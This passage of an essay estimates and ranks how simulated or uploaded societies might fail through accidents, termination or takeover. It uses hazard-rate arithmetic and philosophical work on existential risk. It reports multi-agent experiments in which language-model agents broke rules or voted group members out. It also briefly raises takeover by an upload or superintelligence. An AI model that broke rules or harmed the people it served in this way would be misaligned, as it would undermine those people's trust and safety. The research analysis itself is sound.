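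It would be a mistake to conclude from this table that such societies have a 40% chance of dying out. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each world. They say that they ran each several times with similar overall results, but they make no statistical claims. If a society survives *n* independent runs without a collapse, the highest collapse rate that is still compatible with this at the usual 95% level is

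1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For one run this is 95%, so a single success rules out almost nothing. For 40 runs it is about 7%. Emergence AI ran the experiment, and its paper presents the company's own platform. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes the company as an enterprise AI startup. This commercial interest is a reason for other groups to repeat the experiment, which the published prompts and logs should make easier.

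*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used a much simpler world but ran it far more often. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round. After each harvest the remaining stock doubles, up to a fixed maximum. In the first version the maximum is 100 fish, so the lake can supply 50 a round, and the agents need 35. In the second the maximum falls to 65, which leaves just enough over the whole game, and in the third it falls to 56, which can't feed everyone. In half the main runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. Rehm ran every combination 40 times, with eight language models, and counted how often the group reached the end without anyone starving.

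| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty for all | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough | 5% | 5% |
| Too little | 0% | 2.5% |

Scarcity clearly has an effect. Laws seem to help when fish are plentiful, but after correction for the number of comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

Even here, the failure rate depends on what counts as failure. In the poorest fishery with laws, only 2.5% of groups avoided starvation, but 25% had at least one member left at the end. A group that voted members out could still count as having avoided starvation, because Rehm counted those members separately. When agents could reason at length before acting, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation in the poorest fishery, and all 11 had removed members. When the group instead started with a shared reserve of 100 units, 11 of 40 groups again avoided starvation, but ten of those 11 kept all five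 members.

Small changes in presentation also made a large difference. Rehm held many votes on a law that would remove a member. It passed 8% of the time if the preview named the victim and the removal was immediate, but 55% of the time if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In a separate test in the poorest fishery, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after reading one sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. With slightly different instructions, an experiment might have produced a very different rate of collapse.

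### From a fishery to a civilisation

A collapse rate measured in one of these worlds applies to the conditions that the experimenter chose. To use Rehm's results for a future society, we would need to know how likely it is to face each level of scarcity. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of plenty, just enough and too little are 70%, 20% and 10%. With laws, the groups failed to avoid starvation in 25%, 95% and 97.5% of runs, so the combined failure rate is

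0.7 × 25% + 0.2 × 95% + 0.1 × 97.5% ≈ 46%.

If the chances are instead 95%, 4% and 1%, the failure rate is about 29%. The failure rates come from the experiment, but the chances of scarcity are guesses, like the steps in Saad's chain.

The members would be different too. Brain emulations would have human motives, and most would have lived as humans, whereas these agents are language models, and cheap ones in the case of Emergence World. An agent's behaviour also depends on which models it lives with. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% when they lived among other models. With so much variation between towns, a model's record is little evidence of how emulated humans would behave in a city of millions. Population size matters as well, because a run of bad luck is far more likely to kill all of ten agents than all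 of a million.

The experiments also leave out most of what makes a simulated civilisation fragile. In both, the agents died from shortages or from what they did to one another. Neither experiment tested the risk that the host would lose its records, that someone would seize control of the host, or that whoever runs the simulation would lose interest. A society "survived" if it lasted until the researchers ended the run on schedule, so a count of terminations would include every surviving society.

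Comparisons between conditions may carry over to uploaded societies better than the rates themselves. Rehm's groups with a reserve hardly ever proposed removing anyone, and a stock of spare computing power would plausibly make an uploaded society less inclined to delete its members in a shortage. Researchers could test this with larger groups and different models without first estimating how often shortages will occur.

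## How are the failure modes ranked against one another?

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed 11 ways intelligent life from Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and the shutdown of our simulation third. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth and asteroids tenth. Greene therefore reports shutdown as Bostrom's third most probable cause of human extinction.

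Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion, not as a firm assertion, and gave no probability for any single cause, so we can infer little from it. If the two causes ranked above shutdown are at least as likely, and only one cause can strike, shutdown makes up at most a third of the total risk. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster of any kind below 25%. If the risk were 25% and came entirely from this list, shutdown could rank third with a chance of 8% or of 0.01%.

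Bostrom's paper also doesn't compare shutdown with the other ways a simulated civilisation might fail. Takeover by an upload is first on his separate list of "shrieks", and he doesn't say how the top items of the two lists compare. Accidental deletion of simulated minds is on neither list, and no published work seems to compare it directly with takeover.

The nearest parallel is his ranking of nanotechnology risks, which put deliberate misuse first and accidental misuse only sixth because careful engineers can make accidents very unlikely. But he warned that engineers may not get the chance to take such care. Weapons on high alert, for example, create a risk of accidental war. The same could be true of an uploaded society, but the parallel is too loose to show how much more likely takeover would be.

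The philosopher Toby Ord's later book *The Precipice* contains a table of numerical estimates of existential risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. If two estimates could each be several times too high or too low, we cannot be sure which risk is greater unless the estimates are very far apart.

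### Which failure would strike first?

Suppose that a society could fail through an accident, a termination or a takeover. The hazard rate of each failure is the probability that it occurs in a given year, provided that none has occurred before. These are competing hazards, because only one of them can come first. If the rates are small and constant, the probability that failure *i* comes first is its share of the total:

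*h<sub>i</sub>* / (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> + *h*<sub>3</sub>).

This works because the rates stay in the same proportion to one another every year, so the chance that the first failure is an accident is the same whenever it happens.

For illustration, let the yearly rates be 0.1% for an accident, 0.05% for termination and 0.2% for takeover. The total is 0.35% a year, so the society lasts about 286 years on average. The probability that an accident comes first is 0.1 / 0.35, or about 29%.

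Now suppose that takeover can happen only at the founding, when somebody has to choose the first administrators and write the first rules, and that the chance of it is 20%. In the other 80% of cases, an accident is still twice as likely as termination to come first. The table compares the two versions over the society's whole future and over its first century.

| First failure | Takeover 0.2% a year: ever | Takeover 0.2% a year: first century | Takeover 20% at founding: ever | Takeover 20% at founding: first century |
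|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 29% | 8% | 53% | 7% |
| Termination | 14% | 4% | 27% | 4% |
| Takeover | 57% | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| None | 0% | 70% | 0% | 69% |

Moving the risk of takeover to the founding makes accidents the most likely failure, but only in the long run. Takeover remains the most likely failure during the first century, and accidents take more than 300 years to catch up. Two people who agree on every rate could therefore rank the failures differently if one considers the first century and the other the distant future.

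Which version is more realistic depends on how a takeover would happen. The danger that a new owner will abuse the host returns with every sale, while most of the danger that one upload will get far ahead of everyone else probably comes early, before others have caught up.

The example leaves out societies that become miserable without a takeover, for instance through falling wages. Such a decline may have no clear date, so including it would require deciding how bad life must be, and for how long, before the society counts as failed.

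### Rates on different clocks

When a simulated society runs a thousand times faster than its host, its inhabitants have a thousand years to form conspiracies for every host year in which a fire could break out or the simulator could lose its funding.

Suppose that the rates for accidents and termination are still 0.1% and 0.05% per host year, but the inhabitants face a 0.2% chance of takeover in each simulated year. If 1,000 simulated years pass in each host year, the chance of a takeover in a host year is about 86%, and takeover comes first in about 99.9% of cases. If takeovers come only from new owners outside the simulation, all three rates apply per host year, and takeover again comes first in 57% of cases.

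The three hazard rates can be measured in host years or inhabitants' years, as long as all three use the same unit, because converting them all leaves their shares unchanged. Comparing a data centre's yearly rate of disk failures directly with a yearly rate of coups from human history would be a mistake, because host years and inhabitants' years differ in length.

### What a steady risk does to the far future

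The harm done by a failure depends partly on how long the society would otherwise have lasted. Saad points out that a small, constant yearly chance of shutdown reduces the expected value of the distant future much more than that of the near future. At the 0.05% yearly rate for termination, and with no other dangers, the society has a 95% chance of lasting 100 years but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 10,000. Its expected lifetime is 2,000 years, even if its machines could run for a billion. If those are host years and the society runs a thousand times faster, its expected lifetime is two million years in its own time.

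The conclusion holds only if we are almost certain that the risk exists. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that anyone outside might shut the society down, and a 90% chance that nobody ever will. A society that could otherwise last a billion years then has an expected lifetime of at least 900 million years. Long survival would also be evidence that the risk never existed. After 10,000 years without a shutdown, the 10% chance would have fallen below 0.1%.

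Saad cites Brian Tomasik's essay *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), which reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Tomasik asks whether altruists should try to influence the far future or help people and animals now. He argues that many copies of us may live in short simulations, which take fewer resources to run than long ones. Copies who reason alike will act alike, so a decision to help now is repeated in every copy's world. An attempt to influence the far future achieves nothing in a world that ends within a few centuries.

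Tomasik estimates how many times more valuable it is to work on the far future than on the near term as

*T·D* / (*E*/*N* + *F*).

*T* is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future, where digital minds might feel more intensely. *D* is a discount for the difficulty of influencing anything so distant. *E*/*N* is the ratio of the experience on Earth over the next century or two to all the experience an advanced civilisation could produce. *F* is the fraction of that later experience that occurs in simulations of planets at about our stage.

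The comparison depends heavily on *F*. If nobody ever ran such simulations, *F* would be zero, and with *T* at 10,000, *D* at one in a thousand and *E*/*N* at 10<sup>−30</sup>, work on the far future would be 10<sup>31</sup> times as valuable as work on the near term. Tomasik's rough guess for *F* is one in a million, which reduces the ratio to 10<sup>7</sup>. He expects work on the far future to stay ahead after better analysis, though he admits that other plausible inputs could reverse the result.

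The gain from removing one hazard also depends on which others remain. In the first example, where all three rates are constant, ending the risk of termination lengthens the society's expected life by only 48 years, from 286 to 333, because a takeover or an accident will probably come soon anyway. If takeover is already impossible, ending the same risk adds 333 years.

### Preventing one failure can invite another

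A single design decision can lower one of the three rates and raise another. A central administrator can insist on good backups and test every update before anyone installs it. But that administrator can also reach every copy of every mind, which is the access someone planning a takeover needs. Spreading the society over many independent hosts makes it hard for anyone to seize them all, but small communities may have fewer copies and less experienced engineers.

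Suppose that centralising the society cuts the accident rate from 0.1% to 0.02% a year but raises the takeover rate from 0.2% to 0.3%, while other failures stay at 0.05%. The total rises from 0.35% to 0.37%, so the society is slightly worse off even though it has prevented four-fifths of its accidents. If the takeover rate rose only to 0.25%, the total would fall to 0.32%, and centralising would be worthwhile if the failures were equally bad.

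The case for dispersal depends on whether the aim is to prevent deaths or to preserve the civilisation. For example, 100 communities of equal size might each run on a separate host with a 0.5% yearly chance of accidental deletion. If accidents are independent, at least one community is lost in about 39% of years, but there is almost no chance of losing all of them in the same year. On average, 0.5% of the population dies in accidents each year. With a single central host that has a 0.1% yearly chance of losing everyone, the average is only 0.1%. Dispersal in this example therefore causes more deaths on average, but makes the civilisation far less likely to be lost entirely.

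The table gives a likely order of failures under several assumptions about design. The order is judged from how each failure works, because nobody has measured the rates.

| Design or situation | Likely order | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One expertly run host with a single owner | Takeover, termination, accident | The owner controls every copy |
| Many small hosts with few spare copies | Accident, takeover, termination | Each community is easily lost, but nobody controls them all |
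| Many hosts with the same software | Accident and takeover about equal, then termination | One bad update or one security flaw can reach every host |
| A research run with a planned end | Termination, accident, takeover | The simulator already intends to stop it |
| A simulation its creator has abandoned | Accident, takeover, termination | Nobody repairs the host, and nobody cares enough to stop the run |
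| A fast society that administers its own host | Takeover, accident, termination | Centuries of politics pass in a few months of host time |

One failure can also lead to another. A takeover doesn't end the society, whose members can still die in an accident or a shutdown. At the constant rates used earlier, these dangers total 0.15% a year, so a regime would last about 667 years on average before something deleted it and its subjects. A ruler who improved the backups would lengthen that period. A takeover by a superintelligence might also bring a shutdown sooner if somebody outside fears it.

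### When the less likely failure is worse

A ranking by likelihood alone ignores how bad each failure would be, so a painless shutdown would rank the same as centuries of torture if the two were equally likely. Bostrom measures the size of a risk by its probability, how many people it affects, and how badly it affects them. We can rank the failures on this basis by multiplying the probability of each by the total harm it would do.

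In the version where takeover is a 20% risk at the founding, accidents are the most likely failure at 53%. If deletion, whether by accident or by termination, counts as one unit of harm and takeover counts as ten, the expected harms are 0.53 for accidents, 0.27 for termination and 2 for takeover. Takeover is the least likely of the three failures, but it ranks first by expected harm whenever it is more than about 2.7 times as bad as deletion.

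In *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel argues for more work on risks of severe, large-scale suffering in the far future. He introduces them with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which people can upload minds and run them on very small devices. Anyone who thinks that some lives are worse than no life would rank such suffering as worse than deletion.

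However, this doesn't settle how bad the average takeover would be. Suppose that nine in ten takeovers leave people with restricted but decent lives and do 0.3 units of harm each, while the tenth is horrific and does ten units. The average harm is then 1.27 units, which is below 2.7, so accidents again have the greatest expected harm. The ranking depends on how often rulers would have a reason to make their subjects suffer, and a ruler who only wants the hardware may have no such reason.

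Shutting down a hopelessly miserable society may prevent harm. A single figure for the severity of termination therefore has to average over good and bad societies, and that average depends on how likely the society is to have gone wrong before the shutdown.

How much effort a failure deserves depends on how much anyone can do about it, as well as on its likelihood and expected harm. Bostrom adds that a risk is more serious, other things being equal, if our actions can significantly change its probability. The designers of a host can do a great deal about backups, but the inhabitants of a simulation whose purpose they don't know may be able to do almost nothing about termination, even if it is the most likely way for their world to end.

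### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying probability by harm creates a problem when the imagined harm has no limit. A 10% chance of losing a society of a million people means 100,000 expected deaths. A one in a billion chance that a tyrant tortures 10<sup>18</sup> simulated minds means a billion expected victims. The second figure is 10,000 times the first, and whoever proposed the scenario could raise it further by assuming a larger population.

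Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that we should accept such results. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes it as the view that for every bad outcome, there is a more extreme disaster so bad that even a tiny chance of it is worse. Russell examines two recent arguments for fanaticism and finds neither persuasive. This weakens the case for ranking the most extravagant scenario first, though it does not refute fanaticism.

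Most people would, however, take a 1% chance of disaster seriously. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) discusses the claim that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, even if a model that deserves 99% confidence implies that they are low. The arithmetic is right, but we need a reason to believe the 1%. People often say "1%" when they mean only that something is unlikely. If the real chance of the tyrant with 10<sup>18</sup> victims is one in a billion, calling it 1% overstates the expected harm by a factor of ten million.

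Tomasik discusses another reply, which Hanson proposed for a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for a small sum and claims the power to save or kill an astronomical number of people. Hanson's idea is that the more people a scenario contains, the less likely it is that any particular one of them controls what happens to the rest. If *N* people exist and only a few can decide the fate of all, your chance of being one of those few is roughly *k*/*N* for some constant *k*. The expected number of people you can save is then

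*N* × *k*/*N* = *k*,

however large *N* is. Yudkowsky objected that someone who applied this penalty strictly would have to go on disbelieving the stranger no matter how much evidence appeared.

Hanson's reply has a limited effect on a ranking of failures because it concerns how much power one person has. It is a good reason to doubt that your own choice will decide the fate of 10<sup>18</sup> simulated minds, but not that somebody's choice might.

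### Good stories and long lists

Rankings also depend on how people imagine each failure. One prediction might be that somebody takes control of an uploaded society. Another might be that a resentful engineer waits for a power cut, copies herself 1,000 times and takes control before the lights come back on. The second can't be more probable, because every case of it is also a case of the first, but it may be easier to believe because it explains how the takeover happens. If each of its four details (the engineer, the resentment, the power cut and the copies) has an independent 50% chance of being true of a given takeover, the full story describes only one takeover in 16.

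Bostrom suspects a similar "good-story bias". Much of what people hear about the future comes from films and novels, so disasters that make good plots seem familiar and therefore realistic. He notes that films rarely show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because that would be dull to watch. He suggests giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. An uploaded society that dies because nobody tested its backups would also make a dull film, so we should be wary of ranking accidents low just because they are hard to picture. But the bias is not evidence that accidents are common, and it doesn't show how much higher to rank them.

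Splitting an entry can also change the order. In the first example, takeover ranks above accidents, at 0.2% a year against 0.1%. Suppose the 0.2% consists of 0.08% for abusive owners, 0.07% for administrative software and 0.05% for ambitious uploads. If these are listed separately, accidents come first, though no risk has changed. The order of Bostrom's list also depends on grouping, since nanotechnology appears twice and nuclear war once. The cause ranked third of 11 might have been second or fifth if he had grouped the causes differently.

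### When the argument itself is wrong

Every probability in a ranking comes from some argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated risk is very small. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. A safety report gives us only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The chance we want is

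P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)·P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)·P(not *A*).

Suppose a report calculates a one in a billion risk of catastrophe. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about 1,000 times the reported one, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

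A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the top ones get. They also describe an error in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Before it opened, physicists argued that it was safe because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars. Five years after it started running, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, since nobody could have observed the alternative. The corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, but experts had relied on the argument without noticing the flaw.

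*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same criticism of a later figure. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> that a black hole would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in such a calculation is so much larger that the number is almost irrelevant.

The same problem affects low estimates of accidental deletion. With five independent copies, the calculated monthly chance of losing them all was one in ten billion. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the copies share an unnoticed weakness, and that the monthly risk in that case is one in 2,000. The overall monthly risk is then about one in 200,000, or 50,000 times the calculated figure. Anyone who ranked accidents far below every other failure because of the calculated figure should rank them higher.

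The correction may go the other way for termination. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate but lowers an extremely high one. Suppose someone concludes from reasoning about simulators' purposes that our world, if simulated, has a 90% chance of ending within a few centuries. If there is an even chance that this reasoning is wrong, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is 50%. Engineers' calculations tend to make accidents look very unlikely, and philosophers' arguments can make termination look very likely, so allowing for mistakes should usually bring the two estimates closer together.

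Ord and colleagues concede that no argument can remove the chance of error, but reply that independent arguments can make it much smaller. The Large Hadron Collider's defenders argued first that black holes would evaporate, then that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, and finally that observations of old stars ruled out the dangerous kinds. Each argument mattered only if the earlier ones failed. An uploaded society with separate sites, software and custodians could argue for its safety in the same way.

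They also recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller and more common disasters of the same kind. This is easiest for accidents, because an operator can count corrupted saves and failed restorations long before it loses a whole population. Thefts of computing power would give some indication of how likely a takeover is. The inhabitants of a simulation have no comparable record for termination, because it has no smaller version that they could count. People who run simulations themselves could at least record how often they stop one early, and why.
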